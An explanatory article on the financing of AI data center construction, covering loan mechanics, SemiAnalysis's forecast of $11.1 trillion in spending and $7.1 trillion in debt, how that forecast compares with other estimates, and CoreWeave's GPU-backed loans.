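# The forecast of $11 trillion in AI infrastructure spending and a $7 trillion debt market

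## How AI data centers are built and paid for

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), a paper for the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts about $11.1 trillion in AI capital spending from 2024 to 2029 and about $7.1 trillion in outstanding AI debt by 2029. Borrowers must repay this debt on fixed dates even if nobody rents the computers it paid for. If they cannot pay, banks, insurers and pension funds share the loss.

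### What a campus costs

An AI data center is a building that powers and cools thousands of GPUs, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of these GPUs come from Nvidia. Several data centers on one site make a campus, and the industry measures a campus by the electricity it draws.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that a 200-megawatt data center campus costs about $8.2 billion. A campus of that size uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American households. The estimate includes $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data center facility, and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections. Cooling and other overheads use about a sixth of the electricity. The remaining 167 megawatts can run about 1,170 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which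 are cabinets of 72 GPUs each. At about $4 million each, the racks alone cost roughly $4.7 billion.

Estimates of the cost of a data center's building are fairly consistent, but estimates for the equipment inside it vary much more. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, gives $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell, a range that includes Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million. With GPUs and servers included, the firm's figure is $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, below Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 million, and nearly all of that gap is in the equipment. Any national total that starts from the cost of one campus, as Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032 does, therefore depends heavily on the price of chips.

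The parts also have very different lifespans. Amazon's 2025 accounts, in the copy at edgar.tools, list useful lives of up to forty years for buildings, ten to thirteen for heavy equipment, and five to six for servers and networking equipment. A building or substation can serve several generations of chips. A GPU usually still works after five years, but it rents for less because newer models do the same job for less money and electricity. In January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, and its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* give the pace of AI development as the reason.

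Useful life affects reported profit through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years it is used. GPUs bought for $100 add $20 a year to reported expenses if depreciated over five years, and $16.67 a year over six, though the owner pays $100 either way. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cites investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, examined the useful lives these companies assume and did not find them unreasonable. The dispute matters somewhat less to a lender, which needs to know how much the GPUs would rent or sell for in year three, and an accounting schedule cannot settle that. Rajgopal similarly points out that, for investors, an old chip that still runs may not have earned back its price.

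Buildings are less likely than chips to become obsolete, but they still can. Current AI racks draw well over 100 kilowatts, up from 5 to 10 for racks of ordinary servers, and increasingly need liquid cooling. As a result, many older data centers cannot house them without expensive refitting. American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, according to Fortune (2026), but hyperscalers now ask for shorter terms with options to renew because the equipment they install lasts only four to six years.

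### From cash to borrowing

The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For years they paid for data centers mostly out of operating cash flow, the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in before it buys buildings or machines. Their combined capital spending was about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed their combined operating cash flow. (These totals cover all capital spending, Amazon's warehouses included, so they overstate the AI part somewhat.)

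*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), on the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, dates the crossing earlier, to the third quarter of 2025, when the largest American technology firms first spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. Van Nieuwerburgh's date is for a full year rather than a single quarter, so the two findings are broadly consistent. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, described cloud companies that by October 2026 had orders stretching into 2028 but negative free cash flow. They were building so fast that their capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow.

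A company in that position can sell new shares or borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, argues that new shares are a poor fit because AI share prices are volatile and each issue dilutes existing owners. Borrowing spreads the cost over the years in which the asset earns money. The hyperscalers also had room to borrow because they had long carried less debt than other American companies.

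In an earlier draft of his paper, from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' computing needs for 2025 to 2028 will take roughly $2.9 trillion of investment, more than half of it from outside those companies. Debt makes up about 40 percent of the total. Hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply, where debt often reaches 70 to 80 percent of the cost.

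### Who takes part

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and want far more computing capacity than their current income would buy. In March 2026 neither had a public credit rating, so lenders had little basis for judging them. The labs have therefore usually rented capacity from a hyperscaler, whose credit then backs the financing for the building and the machines.

The hyperscalers build data centers for themselves, rent capacity to the labs and lease space in buildings owned by others. They want capacity quickly and the freedom to leave a site later. Cleary Gottlieb explains that they also want to keep project debt off their balance sheets, where it would put downward pressure on their credit ratings.

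Neoclouds are younger companies, CoreWeave the best known of them, that buy GPUs largely with borrowed money and rent them out. They need affordable credit, which is hard to get because each party wants commitments from others first. Lenders want a signed customer before they commit. Customers want proof that the neocloud has the money for deposits on the equipment. The investors who might supply that money want to see the customer and the lenders first, and the owner of the data center wants all of this in place before renting out space. Nishball and colleagues point out that many neoclouds secure these commitments anyway, often because a private equity firm brings the parties together.

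Data center developers control sites with permits and large power connections, which are scarce. Some, like TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, came from cryptocurrency mining and already had the electricity. Developers want creditworthy tenants on long leases, preferably leases that require the tenant to pay taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Many developers supply only the powered building, so the tenant brings the computers and bears the risk that the chips become outdated.

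Chip makers want to sell more chips to more buyers. Nvidia has a particular reason to find customers other than the hyperscalers, because the hyperscalers also design their own chips. Some suppliers now help their customers borrow by guaranteeing part of the payments.

Banks, insurers and private credit funds all look for fairly predictable returns when they lend, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Nishball and colleagues think most banks still know little about the economics of a GPU cluster and would rather rely on a hyperscaler's promise to pay. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells lenders the data and advice they lack, so it has an interest in making this claim. Insurers collect premiums long before they pay claims, so long, steady loans suit them. Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies and usually hold the loan until it matures.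 Their investors cannot withdraw for about four to eight years, so the funds can wait out a construction period and negotiate unusual terms. Aldasoro and colleagues put the funds' assets at over $2.2 trillion, up from around $100 billion in 2010. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds also supply money, according to Brown's *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (2026).

Morgan Stanley expects private credit to provide about 70 percent of the outside debt for hyperscalers' computing, but banks are still major lenders. They hold about half of the roughly $1.4 trillion that borrowers have already raised through leases, joint ventures and similar structures, according to *史上最大投资潮*, 许's Chinese-language account of a Brookings podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh.

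### How a loan works

Suppose that a neocloud buys the $100 of GPUs with $75 from a lender and $25 of its own. The loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the value of the asset behind it, is 75 percent. Nishball and colleagues give 70 to 80 percent as the usual range for GPUs. The neocloud repays the loan over five years in equal yearly payments, at 6 percent interest:

yearly payment = 75 × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $17.80

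| End of year | Interest | Principal | Loan balance | GPU value, if it falls $20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.50 | $13.30 | $61.70 | $80 |
| 2 | $3.70 | $14.10 | $47.59 | $60 |
| 3 | $2.86 | $14.95 | $32.64 | $40 |
| 4 | $1.96 | $15.85 | $16.80 | $20 |
| 5 | $1.01 | $16.80 | $0 | $0 |

This debt is secured, so if the neocloud stops paying, the lender can take the GPUs that serve as collateral and sell them. An unsecured lender has only a general claim on the company, alongside its other creditors. The collateral covers the debt only if it holds enough of its value. After two years the neocloud owes $47.59, which the lender can recover in full if the GPUs sell for $60. If a new generation of chips has pushed their price down to $40, the lender is $7.59 short.

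Lenders would much rather collect payments than sell used chips, so they look most closely at the borrower's cash flow. The debt service coverage ratio is the cash left in a period after electricity, staff and other running costs, divided by the interest and principal due in that period. When banks decide how much to lend in the newest GPU loans, they want a ratio of at least 1.3, especially in the first few years. Here that means about $23 of cash a year against payments of $17.80, so the cash could fall by 23 percent and still cover the payments.

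A bank also uses the ratio to calculate how much it can lend. If the project can count on only $20 a year, the largest annual payment that keeps the ratio at 1.3 is $15.38, which supports a loan of about $65. The neocloud must then put in $35 of its own money instead of $25.

The ratio protects the lender much more than the owner. At exactly 1.3, the neocloud keeps a little over $5 a year, or about $27 over the five years, on its $25 investment. To make a decent profit, it needs either more cash than the bank's minimum or GPUs that still earn something in year six, so their useful life matters a lot to the owner.

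The interest rate depends mostly on who has promised to pay. Nishball and colleagues put the rate at about 5.9 percent for a five-year loan backed by a hyperscaler, and about 10 percent for the unsecured bonds of a leading neocloud. At 10 percent, the yearly payment on the $75 rises to $19.78, and the cash needed to cover it 1.3 times rises to nearly $26. In SemiAnalysis's model of a neocloud, raising the cost of funding from 5.62 to 10 percent cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent.

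The cheaper loan usually depends on a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. These contracts most often last five years. Their value depends on the customer's ability to pay, so lenders look for a customer with an investment-grade credit rating, which means BBB− or higher from S&P or Baa3 or higher from Moody's. If the customer has one, lenders start with the customer's own borrowing rate and add a premium for the risk that the neocloud builds late or runs the machines badly.

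The neocloud often borrows through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for one transaction. In the example, the neocloud puts its $25 into the vehicle, and the vehicle borrows the $75, owns the GPUs and collects the customer's payments. The lenders then have a claim on one known set of machines and one contract, which the neocloud's other creditors cannot claim if the neocloud fails for an unrelated reason. In return, the lenders generally give up any claim on the rest of the neocloud's property, except where it has given a guarantee.

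## The forecast of $11.1 trillion in spending and $7.1 trillion in debt

Nishball and colleagues published their forecast on July 6, 2026. They expect AI capital spending to total about $11.1 trillion from 2024 through 2029, with "well north of $2T" in 2028 alone. They expect borrowers to owe about $7.1 trillion in AI debt by 2029. People who repeat the forecast often misstate its end date as 2030. At the forecast's pace, that extra year would add over $2 trillion of spending.

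### What the forecast covers

The spending total includes GPUs, their attached networking, storage and general-purpose processors, and the data centers that house them. The debt total includes borrowing by neoclouds, data center developers and hyperscalers. The article doesn't name a region, but its estimates start from GPU shipments, which go to buyers around the world. *“我们没有看空英伟达”！SemiAnalysis又发小作文*, a Chinese news report by 赵 from July 2026, describes the debt as global.

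Both totals rest on SemiAnalysis's own models. One uses chip supply chains to estimate how many GPUs Nvidia will ship, and another estimates data center construction. A third, the AI TCO ("total cost of ownership") Model, calculates what a GPU cluster costs, what it earns and how easily those earnings cover its debt payments. SemiAnalysis sells these models, which contain the detailed breakdowns. The article says GPU loans are usually 70 to 80 percent of the GPUs' value, but it doesn't say how much borrowing or what repayment speeds the $7.1 trillion total assumes. The last part of the article, on how Nvidia's guarantees affect its own accounts, is for subscribers only.

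SemiAnalysis would gain from a large debt market. It sells an index of GPU rental prices and a rating system for neoclouds, and it has done due diligence for clients who put tens of billions of dollars into neoclouds. The article lists tools that lenders will need, such as a way to estimate what used GPUs are worth, and then recommends the company's own products. The forecast may still be right, but this is a good reason to check it against estimates from sources without the same financial interest.

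SemiAnalysis's influence on share prices is also in dispute. Just before the debt forecast came out, according to 赵, SemiAnalysis reported a long delay to one of Nvidia's next server racks, and the shares of several Asian suppliers fell. Nvidia replied that its product plans had not changed. Online critics questioned SemiAnalysis's motives, and it answered that it takes no position on Nvidia's shares.

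Nishball and colleagues are less confident about the debt than their headline number suggests. They write that the appetite to lend "drops off almost entirely" outside five-year deals backed by a hyperscaler's promise, and they warn that hyperscalers can't support trillions of dollars of such deals. At one point they call the total "debt financing needs", which seems the better description. The $7.1 trillion is roughly what buyers would have to owe if they bought all the chips in the forecast, and lenders have not agreed to provide it.

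### The path from 2026

By late 2026, three of the forecast's six years were nearly over. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and roughly double that in 2026. *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026), an investor's map of the AI economy, puts hyperscalers' AI spending at about $235 billion in 2024 and $431 billion in 2025, with $775 billion planned for 2026. Their figures for 2025 differ, probably because they count different companies or treat leased equipment differently. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expect worldwide spending on data centers, including by governments, to reach almost $1 trillion in 2026.

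Suppose, then, that worldwide AI spending was $0.3 trillion in 2024, $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1.0 trillion in 2026. That leaves $9.3 trillion for the last three years. To reach it, spending would have to grow by nearly 70 percent a year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending ($ trillion) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 11.1 |

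This illustrative path is not SemiAnalysis's own, but it is consistent with the company's statement about 2028. Its percentage growth is slightly slower than in 2025 and 2026, when hyperscalers' spending grew by about 80 percent a year, according to Newton's figures. The annual increase in dollars still grows, from $0.5 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2029.

Most analysts expect less spending. Karoui (2026), a strategist's note on dollar and euro bonds in *PIMCO*, cites a consensus that hyperscalers' capital spending will pass $1 trillion a year from 2027. Other buyers would have to add a great deal to bring the world total to $2.8 trillion in 2028. The note also calls the final size of the buildout "deeply uncertain".

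### Other estimates

Forecasters agree fairly well on what a gigawatt of AI data centers costs. Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at about $41 billion. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025) expected the world to add 125 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 for $5.2 trillion, or about $42 billion per gigawatt. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs paper by Lee and Greenbaum (2026), assumes $80,500 for a GPU that uses 3 kilowatts, $15 million per megawatt for the building and $2.5 million per megawatt for new power supply, which works out to just under $40 billion per gigawatt.

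The disagreement is mostly about how many gigawatts companies will build. McKinsey's scenarios ranged from 78 gigawatts for $3.7 trillion to 205 gigawatts for $7.9 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States alone to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. Much of the rest of the paper's $10.3 trillion is early spending on projects that finish after 2032.

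At the same price, SemiAnalysis's $11.1 trillion would pay for about 270 gigawatts over six years, well above McKinsey's fastest scenario and almost 50% more than Van Nieuwerburgh's American total for a period that ends three years later. The 270 gigawatts somewhat overstates what the forecast implies, because some of the money would replace old chips in existing buildings, some would go to sites that open after 2029, and newer chips may cost more per unit of power. Even so, the $11.1 trillion forecast can be right only if utilities can connect new sites much faster than most forecasters think or each gigawatt costs much more than assumed here.

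Chip sales are another source of disagreement. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's consensus for Nvidia's revenue and assume that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on computing equipment. This gives $765 billion of AI capital spending in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion. SemiAnalysis considers the consensus for Nvidia too low, and its figure for 2028 is higher than Goldman's for 2031. Lee and Greenbaum call their total a scenario, not a forecast, and find that it depends most on how long chips stay useful. If companies replace chips every four years instead of every six, they have to buy more over the same period, which can change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

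Some estimates cover only part of the market. Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) reports that the bank's equity analysts expect the large technology companies alone to make $5.3 trillion of capital investments from 2025 to 2030. Bank of America puts AI data center spending over the same years at $5 trillion, according to 许's *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*, a Chinese news report from September 2026. JPMorgan expects $5.5 trillion of spending worldwide by 2030, according to JRJ's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元 小摩：债市有能力消化发债潮、科技巨头仍可加杠杆* (2026). In JPMorgan's June 2026 version of the estimate, debt provides $4.1 trillion of the total. The venture investor Tunguz also puts debt at about $4 trillion.

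The estimates also change quickly. Goldman's rose from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion after the companies reported their results for the first quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) found that Van Nieuwerburgh's total fell from $10.3 trillion to nearly $9 trillion in his October version for the National Bureau of Economic Research, even though that version includes slightly more capacity, 188 gigawatts. Neither version explains the change. A revision of more than $1 trillion within about a month suggests that all of these totals are uncertain by at least $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

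Emmanuel Roman, chief executive of the bond manager Pimco, gave the highest yearly figure at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2026. TMTPost's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026) reports that he expects about $10 trillion of AI financing over five years, or $2 trillion a year. Caixin's *华尔街资管巨头：AI融资或走向过量 警惕转折下行* (2026) also calls it financing, which could include new shares, while Sina Finance (2026) calls it demand for debt. Under either description, Roman's figure is the amount companies will raise over five years, so it isn't directly comparable with the $7.1 trillion that SemiAnalysis expects them to owe on a particular date.

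| Estimate | Period | Region and coverage | Spending | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, July 2026 | 2024–2029 | Apparently worldwide; chips, other equipment, data centers | $11.1 trillion | $7.1 trillion owed by 2029 |
| McKinsey, 2025 | 2025–2030 | Worldwide; AI data centers and their power supply | $5.2 trillion (range $3.7–7.9 trillion) | No estimate |
| JPMorgan, June 2026 | To 2030 | Worldwide; AI infrastructure | $5.5 trillion | $4.1 trillion of the funding |
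| Lee and Greenbaum (Goldman Sachs), May 2026 | 2026–2031 | No region given; chips, data centers, power | $7.6 trillion | No estimate |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | 2025–2030 | Large technology companies only | $5.3 trillion | No total |
| Bank of America, in 许, September 2026 | 2025–2030 | No region given; AI data centers | $5 trillion | $1.2–1.5 trillion of outside financing for eight companies |
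| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 2025–2032 | United States; equipment, data centers, power | $10.3 trillion (nearly $9 trillion in the October version) | No total |
| Pimco's Roman, in TMTPost, November 2026 | Next five years | Worldwide; AI financing | No estimate | About $10 trillion of financing, perhaps all debt |

SemiAnalysis's total averages $1.85 trillion a year. Goldman's $7.6 trillion averages about $1.3 trillion a year, as does Van Nieuwerburgh's total for the United States alone, and Bank of America's averages a little over $0.8 trillion.

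### From spending to debt

It is tempting to divide $7.1 trillion by $11.1 trillion and conclude that debt will pay for 64 percent of the buildout. But the $11.1 trillion is a flow, the sum of everything companies spend over six years, and the $7.1 trillion is a stock, the amount they still owe at the end. Repayments account for the difference:

debt at the end of a year = debt at the start + new borrowing − principal repaid

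The neocloud in the earlier example borrowed $75 to buy $100 of GPUs and repaid the loan over five years at 6 percent. Suppose it takes out an identical loan to make the same purchase at the start of every year from 2024 to 2029.

| Loan taken out in | Amount borrowed | Still owed at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $75 | $0 |
| 2025 | $75 | $0 |
| 2026 | $75 | $16.80 |
| 2027 | $75 | $32.64 |
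| 2028 | $75 | $47.59 |
| 2029 | $75 | $61.70 |
| Total | $450 | $158.73 |

The neocloud has spent $600 and borrowed 75 percent of it, but at the end of 2029 it owes about 26 percent of what it has spent.

The gap narrows when spending grows fast, because most of the loans are recent. If all buyers followed the spending path above and borrowed 75 percent of the money on these terms, they would owe about $5 trillion at the end of 2029, or 45 percent of the $11.1 trillion. Even if they borrowed every dollar, they would owe only $6.7 trillion. So SemiAnalysis's figure of $7.1 trillion makes sense only if borrowers repay much of the debt more slowly than these terms require.

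It is reasonable to expect little principal to come due before 2030. A company that sells an ordinary bond repays the whole principal on the last day, and BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) notes that most of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years. If no principal came due before 2030, the borrowed share of spending would be 64 percent. But buyers might use five-year loans for the computing equipment, which is about two-thirds of the cost of a campus, so that only the remaining third has no principal due before 2030. They would then have to borrow about 87 percent of everything they spend to owe $7.1 trillion. That share would be about 80 percent if they took out the loans throughout each year instead of at the start.

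The true share is therefore probably at least 64 percent. It could be lower only if the $7.1 trillion includes debt for things outside the $11.1 trillion, such as power plants or assets that companies bought before 2024.

### Cash flow or credit

SemiAnalysis expects credit markets to be "the main funding source" for the buildout. Such a high share of borrowing is hard to reconcile with forecasts for the largest buyers. According to 许, Bank of America expects Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius to earn a combined $6.6 trillion in operating cash flow through 2030 and to put $6.9 trillion into capital spending of all kinds. Their operating cash flow would cover about 96 percent of that spending.

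The $300 billion shortfall understates how much the companies will need to raise. Dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions bring it to $800 billion. Microsoft is the only major hyperscaler whose free cash flow is still positive, and the total subtracts its surplus from the other companies' deficits even though Microsoft won't use that money to fund them. This may partly explain why Bank of America estimates that the eight companies will need $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion of outside money in total. Even that is only about a fifth of the forecast $7.1 trillion in debt.

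Bank of America expects the eight companies to spend $2.9 trillion on AI from 2026 to 2028. If AI's share of their spending stays the same in 2029, and if Newton's figures for 2024 and 2025 are correct, their total from 2024 to 2029 comes to about $4.8 trillion. Everyone else would then have to spend more than $6 trillion to reach SemiAnalysis's $11.1 trillion. For the debt forecast to be right as well, they would have to borrow nearly all of it.

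Developers already do some of that borrowing on the hyperscalers' behalf. A developer that borrows to build a data center and leases it to Meta owes the debt, while Meta pays the rent out of its operating cash flow. The hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet obligations have reached $3.1 trillion, $1.3 trillion of which was added in three months. The total includes $1.1 trillion of future lease payments and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments. The same project can therefore appear as a developer's debt in SemiAnalysis's total and as a hyperscaler's future rent in Bank of America's. But this overlap falls far short of closing the gap, because the $6 trillion that other companies would have to spend is more than Bank of America expects all AI data centers worldwide to cost through 2030.

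The figures for 2026 partly support each side. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to sell about $250 billion of debt directly that year, against capital spending of more than $800 billion, so credit was still their smaller source of funding. But AI borrowers of all kinds had raised $568 billion in dollar debt by September, more than half of the $1 trillion in data center spending expected worldwide that year. Debt probably paid for a smaller share of 2026 construction than this suggests, because companies often borrow well before they build and use some of the money to refinance older debt. Goldman expected hyperscalers' direct borrowing to rise to $420 billion in 2027.

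Hyperscalers have a reason to keep borrowing because debt costs them less than equity. Bank of America estimates that their after-tax cost of debt is about 5 percent and that their shareholders require a return of over 11 percent. The advantage is smaller for companies such as Oracle, whose borrowing costs have risen sharply.

### The comparison with mortgages

Nishball and colleagues write that $7 trillion of AI debt would be the second-largest asset-backed market, after American mortgages at just over $13 trillion. Asset-backed debt is secured, but hyperscalers borrow mainly by selling corporate bonds, according to BIS, and these bonds are mostly unsecured.

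A rough adjustment is possible from the $568 billion that AI borrowers raised in 2026. Investment-grade bonds made up $259 billion of it, or 46 percent. Private credit and other privately negotiated loans made up $256 billion, and the rest was high-yield bonds and loans to riskier companies. If all the investment-grade bonds were unsecured and the mix stayed the same, about $3.9 trillion of the $7.1 trillion would have particular assets behind it. (Some investment-grade bonds do have a claim on a data center, while some of the other debt has no collateral, so the error could go either way.)

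In finance, "asset-backed" often refers only to securities that pay investors from a pool of loans or leases. The AI market is much smaller by this definition. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of about $50 billion a year from asset-backed and commercial mortgage-backed securities for AI facilities.

The comparison also sets an apparently worldwide total against one country's mortgages. It gives a useful sense of scale, but the ranking depends on calling all AI debt asset-backed, even though a lender to a neocloud and a buyer of Alphabet bonds face quite different losses if GPU prices fall.

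### Whether lenders have room

SemiAnalysis puts AI debt in 2024 and 2025 at hundreds of billions of dollars. If borrowers owed as much as $1 trillion at the end of 2025, kept borrowing at the pace of early 2026 and repaid nothing, they would owe about $1.8 trillion at the end of 2026. To reach $7.1 trillion by the end of 2029, they would then have to borrow about $1.8 trillion a year more than they repay. That is more than twice what they were on course to borrow in 2026, and close to Roman's $2 trillion.

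The hyperscalers could easily take on some of this debt. They sold about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and Chicago Booth (2026) reports that they passed the 2025 figure in the first half of 2026. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, points out in JRJ's report that the six largest still have less debt relative to their earnings than the average investment-grade company. JPMorgan estimates that they could add about $1.5 trillion without obvious strain. Aliaga thinks the bond market can absorb the new debt. She is also reassured by signed customer contracts, which are growing faster than capital spending at the three largest cloud companies.

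Roman is more doubtful. The $2 trillion a year compares with an American bond market that TMTPost puts at about $12 trillion. That figure must refer to corporate bonds, because the whole market, including government debt, is several times larger. Tunguz's comparison of $4 trillion with 34 percent of the corporate bond market also implies a total of about $12 trillion. According to Caixin, Roman told the conference that AI debt would become too large at some point and that some things would then fail. Roman gave no date or threshold.

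JPMorgan and Roman are partly talking about different limits. JPMorgan's $1.5 trillion is what six very strong borrowers could add to their debt before their own finances suffered. Roman is worried about how much debt investors will hold from all AI borrowers combined. Many bond funds cap what they hold from any one company, and the six hyperscalers' share of the American investment-grade index has doubled in two years, to about 5 percent. Goldman Sachs's chief credit strategist, Amanda Lynam, expects such limits to become "somewhat more binding", though the bank adds that people still disagree about how much they will matter. JPMorgan and Pimco also have a stake in the argument. JPMorgan earns fees when companies sell bonds, and Pimco, which buys them, does better when borrowers have to offer higher yields.

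Other kinds of lender can also lend more. The Daily Star counts nearly $700 billion of commitments to direct-lending and infrastructure funds, and cites a JPMorgan projection of another $150 billion from high-yield bonds and leveraged loans through 2030. The JPMorgan figure already looks low, since AI borrowers raised about $50 billion this way in less than nine months of 2026. Adding three years of asset-backed securities and the hyperscalers' $1.5 trillion brings the total to about $2.5 trillion. The forecast requires at least $5.3 trillion. Banks, insurers that lend directly and bonds from individual data center projects would have to supply the rest, though lenders can also relend what borrowers repay.

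Long-term bonds may be the easiest to sell. PIMCO (2026) calculates that, excluding hyperscalers, 30-year bonds make up less than 10 percent of new investment-grade supply in dollars, the lowest share in several years. Pension funds and insurers that want 30-year bonds therefore have few alternatives to those the hyperscalers issue. A 30-year bond suits a building or a substation, but a company that uses one to buy GPUs will still owe the money long after it has stopped using them.

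AI companies also compete with governments for investors. By September 2026, yields on American government bonds were at their highest since 2008. JRJ attributes this to inflation and expected increases in interest rates, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast from August, attributes it to the scale of AI borrowing. Whatever the cause, lenders who can earn more from government bonds will demand higher interest rates from other borrowers.

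In July 2026, the extra yield that investors demand on AI debt swung sharply, and some companies postponed bond sales. Bank of America's analysts think this kind of market reaction naturally limits borrowing. When debt becomes too expensive, they expect companies to sell shares or convertible bonds instead, or to build less. AI debt could then fall well short of $7.1 trillion without any defaults. The analysts also think that electricity, permits and construction time may limit the buildout before financing does, whereas SemiAnalysis now ranks financing among the biggest obstacles.

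## CoreWeave: lending against a large customer's contract

CoreWeave took out its first loan against GPUs in 2023. By September 2026 it had seven such loans, and in December it sold an eighth. In March 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced a loan of up to $8.5 billion, which it called the first investment-grade financing secured by AI computing equipment and a customer contract. The customer was Meta. Moody's rated the loan A3, although CoreWeave's own rating is below investment grade, or "junk".

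### From a signed contract to a repaid loan

The customer first signs a take-or-pay contract, usually for about five years. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), the March loan is backed by contracts worth at least $19 billion that commit Meta to buy computing capacity from CoreWeave over several years.

CoreWeave then sets up a special-purpose vehicle to borrow against the contract. The March loan is a delayed-draw term loan, which means the lenders commit the money at signing and the vehicle draws it in stages as it needs equipment. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) reports that the vehicle could draw about $7.5 billion at first and the full $8.5 billion once the equipment was running steadily.

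CoreWeave buys the GPUs and sells them to the vehicle, which pays with the borrowed money. The lenders finance up to 90 percent of the equipment's cost. At 90 percent, $8.5 billion in debt goes toward about $9.4 billion of equipment, and CoreWeave has to provide the remaining $0.9 billion.

Once the GPUs are running, Meta's payments go into the vehicle's own account. The lenders have first claim on that cash, and CoreWeave gets what is left. Principal payments begin by mid-2027, site by site, and the loan matures in March 2032. The contracts are worth more than twice the loan, but that money also has to cover electricity, data center rent and interest.

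The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared the seven loan agreements with the quarterly report that CoreWeave filed in November 2026. CoreWeave numbers its delayed-draw term loans, or DDTLs:

| Loan | Owed on September 30, 2026 | Customers behind it | Share of equipment cost financed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | $1.14 billion | – | – |
| DDTL 2.0 | $2.80 billion | Some investment-grade, some not | 90% or 60% |
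| DDTL 2.1 | $2.49 billion | Reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI | 90% or 75% |
| DDTL 3.0 | $2.32 billion | OpenAI | – |
| DDTL 4.0 (March 2026) | $4.58 billion | Meta | 90% |
| DDTL 5.0 | $2.75 billion | Two contracts, customers undisclosed | – |
| DDTL 5.5 (August 2026) | $1.56 billion | Contracts averaging three years | 70% |
| Total | $17.64 billion | | |

More than half of this debt depends on just three customers: Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta.

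### Whose credit sets the rate

The fixed-rate part of the Meta-backed loan cost about 5.9 percent. According to Nishball and colleagues, that was 0.9 points above the 5.0 percent yield on Meta's own five-year bonds and about 4 points below the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured ones. On $8.5 billion, the 4-point difference saves CoreWeave roughly $350 million a year.

Collateral explains some of the saving, since the loan has GPUs behind it and the bonds do not. But the terms of CoreWeave's other loans suggest that the customer matters more. Under DDTL 2.0, lenders will finance 90 percent of the equipment if the customer is investment-grade and only 60 percent if it is not. For the weaker customers they charge 13 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark American interest rate, compared with 2.25 points on the floating-rate part of the Meta-backed loan. Both borrowers are CoreWeave vehicles that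 put up GPUs as collateral.

CoreWeave's own guarantee seems to add much less than the customer's contract. CoreWeave guarantees all of its GPU loans at least in part, except the Meta-backed one. Yet that loan is rated five steps higher than DDTL 5.0, a guaranteed loan that CoreWeave says Moody's rated Ba2.

Lenders still depend on CoreWeave to deliver the computing, because even under a take-or-pay contract the customer owes nothing for capacity until CoreWeave makes it available. Cape Fear Advisors' companion article *CoreWeave* (2026) notes that Meta's master agreement lets it recover prepaid fees if events outside CoreWeave's control delay service for long enough. OpenAI's agreement lets it cancel an order after a 30-day delay.

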